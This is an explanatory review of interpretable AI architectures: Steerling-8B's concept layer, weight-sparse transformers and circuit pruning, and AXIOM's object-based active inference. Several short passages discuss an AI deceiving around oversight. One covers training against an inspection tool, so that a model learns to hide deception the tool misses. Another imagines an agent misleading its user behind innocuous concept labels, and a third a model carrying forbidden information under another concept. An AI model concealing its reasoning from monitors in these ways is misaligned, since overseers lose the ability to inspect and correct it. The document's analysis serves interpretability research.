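Steerling is built on a transformer. Most language models generate text from left to right, but Steerling starts with a block of 64 blanks. It fills in the blank it can predict with the most confidence, processes the block again, and repeats until no blanks are left. Then it starts the next block.

The blanks also help to show which words of the prompt mattered. Researchers measure a word's influence by comparing the model's output with and without the word. An ordinary model isn't trained on text with missing words, so its output without the word may be meaningless. Steerling's training text contained many blanks, so replacing a word with a blank should give a more meaningful comparison.

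For each position in the text, the backbone produces h, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises what it has worked out there. An ordinary transformer would turn h directly into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits it into

h = k + u + ε

where k comes from known concepts, which are the ones with Atlas labels, u comes from about 100,000 concepts that the model found for itself and nobody named in advance, and ε is the residual, which is whatever remains.

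To compute k, a small network estimates how active each known concept is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each concept has its own direction, also a list of 4,096 numbers. The layer multiplies each direction by the concept's activation and adds up the results. The finished model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones.

The last step is linear, so each word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with fixed weights for that word. Adding vectors together therefore adds their scores, and each concept's contribution to a word's score can be calculated exactly.

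Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, demonstrates the model on a prompt from a tenant whose landlord won't return a security deposit. One of the active concepts is number 12348, "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". Suppose the next words so far are "my landlord is keeping my", and the model is choosing between "deposit" and "keys". With invented numbers, the contributions might be:

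| Contribution | "deposit" | "keys" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord law | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Household budgets | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Informal tone | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | **4.5** | **2.5** |

If the tenancy law concept has an activation of 0.6, and its direction gives 4.0 points to "deposit" and 0.5 to "keys", it adds 0.6 × 4.0 = 2.4 to the score for "deposit" and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the score for "keys". The model converts total scores into probabilities using the exponential function. If these were the only two words, and their total scores were 4.5 and 2.5, "deposit" would have a probability of e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^2.5), or 88 percent.

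If someone suppresses tenancy law by setting its activation to zero and changing nothing else, the score of "deposit" falls to 2.1 and that of "keys" to 2.2, so the probability of "deposit" drops to 48 percent. This requires no retraining, and anyone with the table could predict the result. But "deposit" is still almost as likely as "keys", mostly because the unknown concepts and the residual also support it.

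### Making the model use its concepts

The residual is defined as ε = h − k − u, so k + u + ε equals h whatever k and u are. When the finished model runs with its residual, the last step therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the concept layer. Anyone could subtract an arbitrary direction labelled "gardening" from h in an ordinary transformer, call the rest a residual and get an equally exact sum, so exactness alone is not evidence that the concepts matter.

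The evidence has to come from how Guide Labs trained the model. One part of the loss penalises wrong estimates of which concepts a chunk contains. Another trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out, which shrinks the residual. A third discourages overlap between known and unknown concepts. Training also deletes the residual at random, 10 percent of the time at first and 30 percent later, so the model has to learn to work without it.

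Madsen and colleagues measure the result by the share of a word's score that passes through the concept layer, ignoring plus and minus signs. This share was 88 percent for the base model and 89 percent after it was trained to follow instructions, but it combines known and unknown concepts. In the invented table, "keys" would count as 76 percent explained because 0.6 of its 2.5 points come from the residual, yet the named concepts together contribute 0.2 points, or 8 percent. A separate figure for the named concepts would show much better whether people can read the model.

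Guide Labs reported in February that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In smaller trial models, Madsen and colleagues found that designing the model without a residual reduced capability enough that they kept the residual. These results are compatible, because a model trained with a residual may perform nearly as well without it on some tasks. But the residual evidently carries some useful information.

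### The cost in capability

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, the team trained ordinary left-to-right models and models that fill in blanks, each with and without the layer. The backbones ranged from about 10 million to several billion weights. The team trained several sizes of model with the same amount of computing, recorded the lowest loss, and then repeated this with more computing.

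Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the gap in loss between models with and without the concept layer stays small and constant over a thousandfold range of compute, and that the penalty does not grow as models get bigger. The measurements mostly support the second claim. For the left-to-right models, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 13 percent without the layer and 15 percent with it; for the other models, the figures were about 11 and 15 percent. Taken literally, these figures mean the gap narrows, but Madsen and colleagues warn against reading much into this. In the smallest models, the concept layer is far larger than the backbone, which makes their losses unusually high and the later improvement look steep.

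The range is also narrower than the headline suggests. Among the small models, the largest computing budget was about 17 times the smallest for those without the concept layer, and 31 times for those with it. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only when Steerling is included, because it took roughly 250 times as much computing as the largest budget in the comparison. The team did not report an 8-billion-weight model without the concept layer, so the gap at that size is an extrapolation. The trend from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling. Its actual loss was 2.72, which is worse than predicted but close for such a large extrapolation.

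The concept layer accounts for about 4 percent of Steerling's weights. It would make up less than 1 percent of a frontier model's weights if the concept library stayed the same size, but the team hopes to expand the library to millions of concepts.

On seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, the base model averaged 51.6 percent. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing, averaged about 58 percent. Steerling's average is about 11 percent lower in relative terms, close to the "within 10%" that the company advertises. Steerling beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which both used about twice as much computing. LLaDA 8B, which fills in blanks as Steerling does and also used about twice as much computing, scored 61.8 percent.

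Instruction training widened the difference. The instruction-trained version of Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on a harder set of six benchmarks, about 26 percent lower than the 45.4 percent average of five comparable models. It scored 49 percent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 79 percent for LLaDA.

Some of this comes from how the model was trained, not from its use of concepts. The first stage of training, on 1.2 trillion tokens, included little mathematics or code. In the second half of that stage, the team also hid too many words, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by about a quarter before they repaired the damage in a further stage. A more experienced team might do better with the same design. Even so, the models it was compared with are small and date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has shown that a frontier model could keep its abilities with such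 a layer.

### Steering as a test

If the model really uses its concepts to produce text, changing a concept should change the text. Nguyen tested this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. The system added a concept's direction to the model's calculations, and a language model scored the results. The average score for expressing the concept rose from almost zero to 0.78, and the text kept 84 percent of its original quality.

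Madsen and colleagues later compared steering with simply asking for the concept in the prompt. They used a version from the end of the first training stage and 72 concepts, with scores from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering increased the concept's presence in the text but made the writing much worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, did not respond at all. When the researchers added the direction for one of these concepts to the backbone's calculations, its activation in the concept layer stayed near zero. The backbone apparently did not use the same direction for these concepts that the last step used to produce words.

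The researchers thought the problem was that the model had never encountered an added concept in training. They trained it further with four passes through about 400 million tokens of text with labels on individual words. Whenever the training program added a concept, it rewarded the model for registering the concept and for producing words associated with it. This raised the combined score to 1.15, almost exactly what prompting had achieved on the earlier version.

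Removing a concept also takes more than setting one number to zero. The paper's method pushes the backbone away from the concept and lowers the score of every word the concept would favour. It leaves alone the words the concept would make less likely, because subtracting the concept's direction raised their scores. For example, subtracting a concept about academic publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The method may be effective, but it works partly by discouraging particular words, so a model could still give the landlord's legal position in unusual vocabulary.

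In its release announcement, Guide Labs suggested that controlling concepts could replace thousands of safety training examples. The steering tests do not settle this, because they measured whether text was fluent and on topic, not whether a determined user could still get dangerous instructions.

### Names that leave something out

A concept's activation can carry information that its label does not mention. Researchers call this concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose its activation is 0.80 for women's matches and 0.85 for men's, and its direction slightly raises the score of "he". The extra 0.05 then helps the model choose the right pronoun, but anyone reading the table would see only "sports". With 32 known concepts active at once, such small differences could carry a good deal of hidden information.

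Ordinary language training encourages leakage, because any information that helps predict a word lowers the loss. Early in training, the team counteracted this by often replacing the model's own estimates with the Atlas labels. A label is either present or absent, so it can't carry extra information in its decimals as an estimate can. But there are no labels when people use the model, so it eventually has to rely on its own estimates. The team therefore reduced the replacements to half of the time during the first stage and to none by the end of the second, which means the final model had trained for a while without that protection.

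The measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, also got worse at the end. It fell from 1.9 to 1.5 during the second stage, then rose to 2.9 when the team trained the model to follow instructions. This doesn't measure leakage directly, but it suggests that named and unnamed information were least clearly separated in the version people would talk to.

A pseudonymous forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic worry that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. If training punishes a model whenever the tool detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the tool misses.

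### How far the definition answers

Madsen and colleagues anticipate much of this in their definition of a faithful explanation. It has to predict what happens when somebody changes the thing it refers to:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in a word's score, Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, and ξ is a tolerance. The change must also be of a kind that the model met in training. For a model to be inherently interpretable, they add that the concept has to take part in computing the score, that its label has to describe what it encodes, and that the concepts together have to account for some minimum share of the prediction.

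This answers the forum post at the last step, where removing a contribution of 2.4 lowers the word's score by exactly 2.4, so ξ is zero and the concept has a causal effect. Rudin's complaint about explanations that are wrong in one case out of ten does not apply to that calculation. Steerling is also less exposed to the forbidden technique than the post implies, because its training rewards it for recognising what a text is about, and nothing in that reward favours hiding a thought.

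The definition does not show that the label is right. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if "sports" also encodes gender, its contribution is still exactly correct, but the description is incomplete. In their main check, Mistral, which also wrote the labels, rated how well each label matched the words its concept raises most. The average was 3.8 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a good match with some noise. The rating would not detect small differences in activation like those between men's and women's matches.

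The definition also does not cover the backbone. Suppose a bank used a model like Steerling to decide on loans, and the largest contribution to "refuse" came from "financial unreliability". The bank would know exactly how much that concept counted, but not why the backbone had activated it for this applicant, which is what the applicant would ask. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim to understand every neuron. Weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, are an attempt to make the connections inside a network readable.

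Tracing an output to the prompt or to the training data also has limits. The calculation of which prompt words mattered is approximate, unlike the sum over concepts. For training data, the system looks for passages that resemble the output. The release announcement says that it finds the data that "drove the output", but the paper doesn't claim this, because that would require estimating what the model would have written without those passages.

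The biggest gap for safety may be that Steerling's labels mostly describe what a text is about, rather than the goal behind it. An agent planning to mislead its user might produce a reassuring message whose main concepts were accurately labelled "customer service" and "friendly tone". The plan would be in the backbone or among the 100,000 unknown concepts. Steerling therefore reduces the problem of unreadable weights at one point in the model but does little about implicit agency.

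It might still help people notice a bad reason, such as an applicant's ethnicity contributing to a refusal. Madsen and colleagues want to go further and train future models with rewards that depend on which concepts they use. This is much closer to the technique that the forum post warns about. If a bank penalised its model for using "ethnicity", the model might learn to carry the same information under "neighbourhood".

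## Weight-sparse transformers, networks with few enough connections to read

The backbone of Steerling-8B is still an unreadable transformer. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make a transformer readable by removing nearly all of its connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For a few simple tasks, the researchers could follow the computation from the first layer to the answer.

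### Many concepts in the same neurons

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns.

Suppose a network has two neurons for three topics. It could represent cats as (1, 0), tax as (−0.5, 0.87) and rain as (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. To check for a topic, a later neuron multiplies each of the two values by the matching number in that topic's arrow and adds the results. If the text is about cats, the check for cats gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. Many artificial neurons output zero when their total is negative, so only the check for cats registers. If the text is about cats and tax, the two neurons hold (0.5, 0.87),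 and the checks for cats and tax each give only about 0.5. The scheme works well as long as few topics occur together, but someone watching only the first neuron would see it react to all three.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, estimated how much mixing there can be. They trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. All 20 neurons they inspected by hand had a clear meaning, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. They then trained an ordinary, dense layer to do the same job, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original ones.

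Superposition also makes the connections misleading. Research in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about how networks work internally, describes "interference weights", which link unrelated concepts. The −0.5 between cats and tax is a small example. Even someone who knew what every pattern meant could mistake such a link for part of the computation.

### Setting most weights to zero

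Gao and colleagues train their models in the ordinary way, with one extra step. After every update, the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each layer's tables and sets the rest to zero. If it could keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can return if a later update moves it far enough from zero. The program starts by keeping all the weights and gradually lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training.

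Weight sparsity discourages superposition, which requires more weights. If a concept has one channel to itself, ten neurons can read it through ten weights. If the network spreads the concept over ten channels, the same neurons need 100 weights. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, while one in a sparse model connects to only a few dozen.

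That is still too much to read at once, so the researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one task. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. In a process called pruning, a program gives every node an on/off switch and searches for the smallest set of nodes that can do the task. The program freezes each switched-off node at its average value over the training text, so the node can no longer respond to the input. The remaining circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

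The team wrote 20 tasks for models trained on Python code. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue a program, such as `.add` or `+=` after a variable that holds a set.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

One neuron in the first layer is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the text. An attention head gives each position a key and a value, and gives the current position a query. It multiplies the query by every key, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the values. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.

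With invented numbers, suppose the text has six tokens so far, the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 everywhere else. The opening mark's share is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5) ≈ 0.97

If the value is −1 for a single quote, 1 for a double quote and 0 for other tokens, the attention head outputs −0.97 after `print('hello`. The last weights turn a negative output into a higher score for a closing single quote.

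The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to different things. The diagram is therefore a complete account of how the model closes strings in the task's examples, but not of everything the circuit's parts do.

### Counting brackets, and a predicted mistake

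A second task is to close a list in Python. A simple list needs one closing bracket, while a nested list may need two. The team reduced the circuit to 7 nodes and 4 edges. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head attends almost equally to every position, so it returns the average of that channel across the text. A second head predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

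The model compares the average number of opening brackets per token with a threshold instead of counting the brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a simple list with one has 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should wrongly predict a single closing bracket. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake by raising the average for a simple list.

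Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them. The long list caused errors in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability. This is the best result in the paper. The researchers found a design fault by reading the circuit, much as an engineer would find one by reading a drawing.

To get a drawing that simple, the researchers merged redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217. They think this circuit would be difficult to find without knowing the task in advance. They studied only three circuits this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

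### Smaller circuits, at a price

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. The circuits were sufficient, since each could still do its task with every other node frozen. They were also necessary, because the rest of the model did the task badly when the researchers deleted only the circuit. The necessity test is an important addition because the search looks for nodes that can do the task on their own, which partly builds in sufficiency.

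Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model can have both smaller circuits and better predictions. For example, a million nonzero weights is 100 per neuron in a network of 10,000 neurons, but only 10 per neuron in a network of 100,000. The larger network has more neurons available to represent concepts separately, and more places where training can put the nonzero weights.

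Making sparse models larger may not be enough, because Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, which is a problem because developers rely on huge amounts of text to make models capable. Guide Labs, by contrast, reports that the penalty for Steerling's concept layer stays steady as models grow.

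The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on numbers scattered among zeros. The researchers expect considerable improvements from better software. But they think sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to deliver each weight to the right place.

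They conclude that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". In a forum post announcing the work, Leo Gao (2025), the first author, says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Researchers could use it to develop a general theory of how such systems think. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao also writes that having to train a special model is a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits. The team therefore sees the method mainly as a scientific instrument, not a safer way to build products.

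In a comment on Gao's announcement, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. For implicit agency, this is the most important question. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous even under optimistic assumptions, and that people might need AI to interpret them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

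### Bridges to ordinary models

Since companies will keep using dense models, Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to work in parallel, connected by translators called bridges. Before each attention step and each layer of neurons, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and the other half converts it back. Training rewards accurate translation and also requires the pair to reproduce the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

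The researchers then looked for a readable node in the sparse model, changed it, and translated the change into the dense model. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the node that tracks the type of quotation mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the other test, they changed a node that marks lines such as `while True`, which must end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to put a colon after `return True`, where it does not belong, but this effect was weaker.

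Both tests used the same dense model, which has only four layers, and the researchers chose the nodes by hand. The tests show that the translated changes push the dense model in the expected direction, but not that it closes strings by the same steps as the sparse model. A bridge is also a form of post-hoc interpretability, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies. The team suggests building bridges only for narrow, important behaviours such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model.

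Deleting weights from a finished model may not make its circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits in pruned versions of an image network were slightly larger than in the original, by less than one percentage point of the network's nodes in the main comparison. Some of these versions were missing 70 percent of their weights, far less than the 99.9 percent missing from OpenAI's sparsest models, so the comparison with those models isn't exact. Still, the result suggests that a network has to learn with few connections to become simpler.

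Ordinary networks may also be easier to read than people assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe an ordinary language model's activity as sparsely with its neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for untangling superposition after training. If people can trace useful circuits through ordinary neurons, a hundredfold increase in computing is harder to justify.

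### Whether the circuits are real

A pruned circuit can do a task without showing how the full model does it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", or with "when" if the name was female. This circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95 percent of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

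Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori then tested sentences in which both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so someone who studied one of them would have learned a rule that the model doesn't follow.

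Pruning can mislead in this way because it removes so much. A large network contains many parts whose effects cancel out, and a search free to delete any of them can leave behind a mechanism that the full network never uses. One reader of Drori's post suggested a tougher test, in which an opponent chooses which nodes outside the circuit to switch off, trying to make the result as bad as possible. A circuit that works only because of a lucky set of deletions would fail this test. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, one tool for ordinary networks can also mislead, by turning a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps that gives the same answers.

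Drori criticizes the pruning, not sparse training. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's team used averages, and concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass the strictest tests. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because researchers used it to predict a mistake that the complete model then made. Most of the other circuits behind the 16-fold figure have no such prediction to support them, and nobody has yet repeated that comparison with a stricter pruning method.

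### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying single weights across ordinary text. They remove one weight and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for those places, such as "the word is 'import' or 'from'". The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies repairs at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25 percent. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules too broad to explain anything.

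They tested the rules on text that the language model had not seen, first on one sample and then, more strictly, on ten. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 35% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 5% | 0.4% |

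Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and were trained on the same text. By the stricter test, a weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to have a reliable rule as a weight in the other. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron appears to detect numbers in general, while its nine incoming weights have more specific roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

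That leaves 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the most readable model without a reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear meaning that the method cannot express, since its rules rarely cover more than two or three neighbouring tokens and cannot refer to ideas such as "this phrase is about a person". A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

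### Other readable designs

Limiting how many neurons are active, as Korznikov and colleagues did, appears to take much less compute than limiting the weights. They had a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time for their sparse model and 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons in each layer to match the dense one. But the sparse model has only five layers and writes children's stories, and the method does not make its attention heads easier to read.

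The softmax linear unit (SoLU), an earlier design from 2022, multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of the total after an exponential function is applied to all the inputs. Inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so the strongest neuron suppresses the others. More neurons then have a single clear meaning. However, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the weakly active neurons still carry many mixed concepts, and a later rescaling step can make their values large again, so the superposition has moved to where it is harder to see. The survey treats this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight sparsity does, but lists unstable training and difficulty with scale as weight sparsity's main limitations.

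Kolmogorov–Arnold networks change what a connection is. Instead of multiplying by a weight, each connection applies a curve that it has learned, and each node adds up the results. Two layers are enough to multiply two numbers, because

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

One node in the first layer adds x and y, and another adds their squares. The last node takes half the square of the first result and subtracts half of the second. A person can plot each curve, recognise a square or a straight line, and write down the formula. Researchers have used such networks to rediscover known equations in physics. But Barez and colleagues note that these networks take more compute to train than standard layers, and that nobody has convincingly shown them working at the scale of a large language model.

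## AXIOM and neurosymbolic systems, built from objects, rules and probabilities

The Canadian company VERSES introduced AXIOM in 2025. Unlike weight-sparse transformers, which are neural networks with most of their connections missing, AXIOM contains no neural network. It learns simple video games by building a model out of objects, laws of motion and probabilities. Other researchers build hybrids called neurosymbolic systems, which use neural networks for seeing and moving, and use a program that follows explicit rules for planning.

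AXIOM is based on active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who was VERSES's chief scientist. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of what causes its observations and updates the model after each one. It then chooses actions that should bring good outcomes or reduce its uncertainty. Earlier systems of this kind mostly handled small tasks, using a model that people had designed for each one. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) intended AXIOM to be a single design that could learn many games.

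### How AXIOM learns a game

AXIOM first divides the screen into objects. It describes each of the frame's 33,600 pixels with five numbers, three for colour and two for position. It models the frame as a collection of blobs, each with a position, colour, width and height, and assigns each pixel to the blob that best accounts for it.

AXIOM then sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. Two small red squares get the same type, so whatever AXIOM learns about one also applies to the other.

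A third component holds a set of simple laws of motion, which all the objects share. Each law predicts an object's next state from its present one:

x′ = Dx + b

If x is a ball's height, the law for falling might have D = 1 and b = −2, so the ball drops two units per frame. The last component predicts which law will apply next and what reward will follow. It uses the object's type and position, the type and distance of the nearest object, and the player's action. For example, it might learn that a ball close to the paddle switches from falling to rising.

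AXIOM adds to its model whenever the existing parts predict badly. Suppose the ball is at height 0 and the law for falling predicts that it will move to −2, but in the next frame it is at 2. AXIOM treats each prediction as the centre of a bell curve. If the curve has a variance of 2, an error of e makes an observation exp(−e²/4) times as likely as a perfect match, so the error of 4 here makes it about 2 percent as likely. If that is below a threshold, AXIOM creates a new law, for rising, from this one event. A neural network would instead adjust its weights slightly and need many more examples.

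Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging pairs of the parts that describe interactions, because a model that only grew with each surprise would soon become a list of separate memories. It keeps a merger if it improves a measure of how well the model predicts rewards and movements. For example, if the player lost a point when the ball hit the bottom left of the screen and another when it hit the bottom right, AXIOM can merge the two events into a rule that covers the whole bottom edge.

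To choose an action, AXIOM imagines between 64 and 512 sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead. It then scores each sequence, roughly as

score = expected reward + expected information gain

Information gain is AXIOM's estimate of how much a sequence of actions would reveal about the way objects interact. In an invented example, a familiar sequence scores 0.6 for reward and 0.1 for information, for a total of 0.7, and an unfamiliar one scores 0.3 and 0.5, for a total of 0.8. AXIOM tries the unfamiliar sequence because its total is higher. Once AXIOM has observed the result, that sequence's information score might drop to 0.1, which would lower its total to 0.4, and AXIOM would return to the familiar sequence.

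### Ten games, 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems known for learning quickly. BBF learns which actions pay off without building a world model, while DreamerV3 trains a neural network to serve as one. Each system played ten games for 10,000 steps per game, and the researchers repeated everything ten times. The table gives the average total reward:

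| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM was far ahead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. It also had the best averages in Bounce and Impact, but scores varied so much between runs that its lead over DreamerV3 is uncertain. AXIOM had the lowest average in Cross and Drive, although the paper claims that it did at least as well as both rivals in every game.

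AXIOM's models had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model took AXIOM 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM needed another 252 to 534 milliseconds to plan, and BBF does no planning, so AXIOM was slower than BBF overall.

The researchers created the games for this test, and the games fit AXIOM's assumptions about the world, with plain shapes in single colours that move smoothly and only occasionally interact. People can learn to play them within minutes. BBF and DreamerV3 seemed to be playing some of the games at random after 10,000 steps, but both eventually improved at those games with more practice. The test therefore shows that AXIOM can learn quickly when its assumptions are right, but it gives little evidence of how well AXIOM would do in a messier environment.

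Removing merging from AXIOM cut its score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Without information gain, its average score was higher in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that seeking information could lead AXIOM into situations where it loses points. A robot that explored in the same way might break something to find out what happens.

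People can inspect the finished model by drawing its parts on the screen. In Impact, a red patch along the bottom marks where AXIOM predicts it will lose points by missing the ball. People can also correct the model. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM classified them as new types and had to relearn their behaviour. But the model keeps colour and shape separate, so the researchers could prepare it for such a change by having it identify objects by shape alone, and it then maintained its performance. Nobody could make such a precise change by editing DreamerV3's weights.

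VERSES reports that another company, Soothsayer Analytics, independently validated the game results. VERSES also worked on robots for chores such as tidying a room and setting a table, according to Robotics 24/7's *VERSES unveils robotics architecture that works without model pre-training*. VERSES (2026) announced that its two founders resigned in February 2026. In June, the company said that Friston had resigned and that it would end its AI research, partly because of limited capital and the state of its products. The largest effort to develop AXIOM has therefore stopped, though a company can fail for reasons unrelated to its science.

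Research on active inference continues at a modest scale. *JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark for such systems released in October, is another game like Pong, and it leaves problems such as more efficient planning to future work. People had supplied AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects, and Heins and colleagues had hoped to extend it to Atari games and Minecraft by having it discover those assumptions from data.

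### A robot that plans with rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks recognise patterns well, but that reliable AI also needs explicit rules and an explicit model of the world. A rule such as "never put a larger block on a smaller one" applies to any number of blocks, including ones the system has never seen. A network trained on examples may learn something that works only for similar cases. Marcus has praised VERSES for building structure into its models when, in his view, much of the field refuses to.

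Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a robot experiment at Tufts University as evidence. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *The Price Is Not Right*. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack from one place to another, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. Three pieces take at least seven moves and four take at least fifteen.

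The neurosymbolic robot begins with two camera images. A neural network finds the blocks in them, and a smaller learned model estimates where each block is. A symbolic planner then works with statements such as "red is on blue" and with rules for changing them. A simplified rule might look like this:

```
move A from B to C
  allowed if: A and C have nothing on top, and C is larger than A
  result:     A is on C, and B has nothing on top
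```

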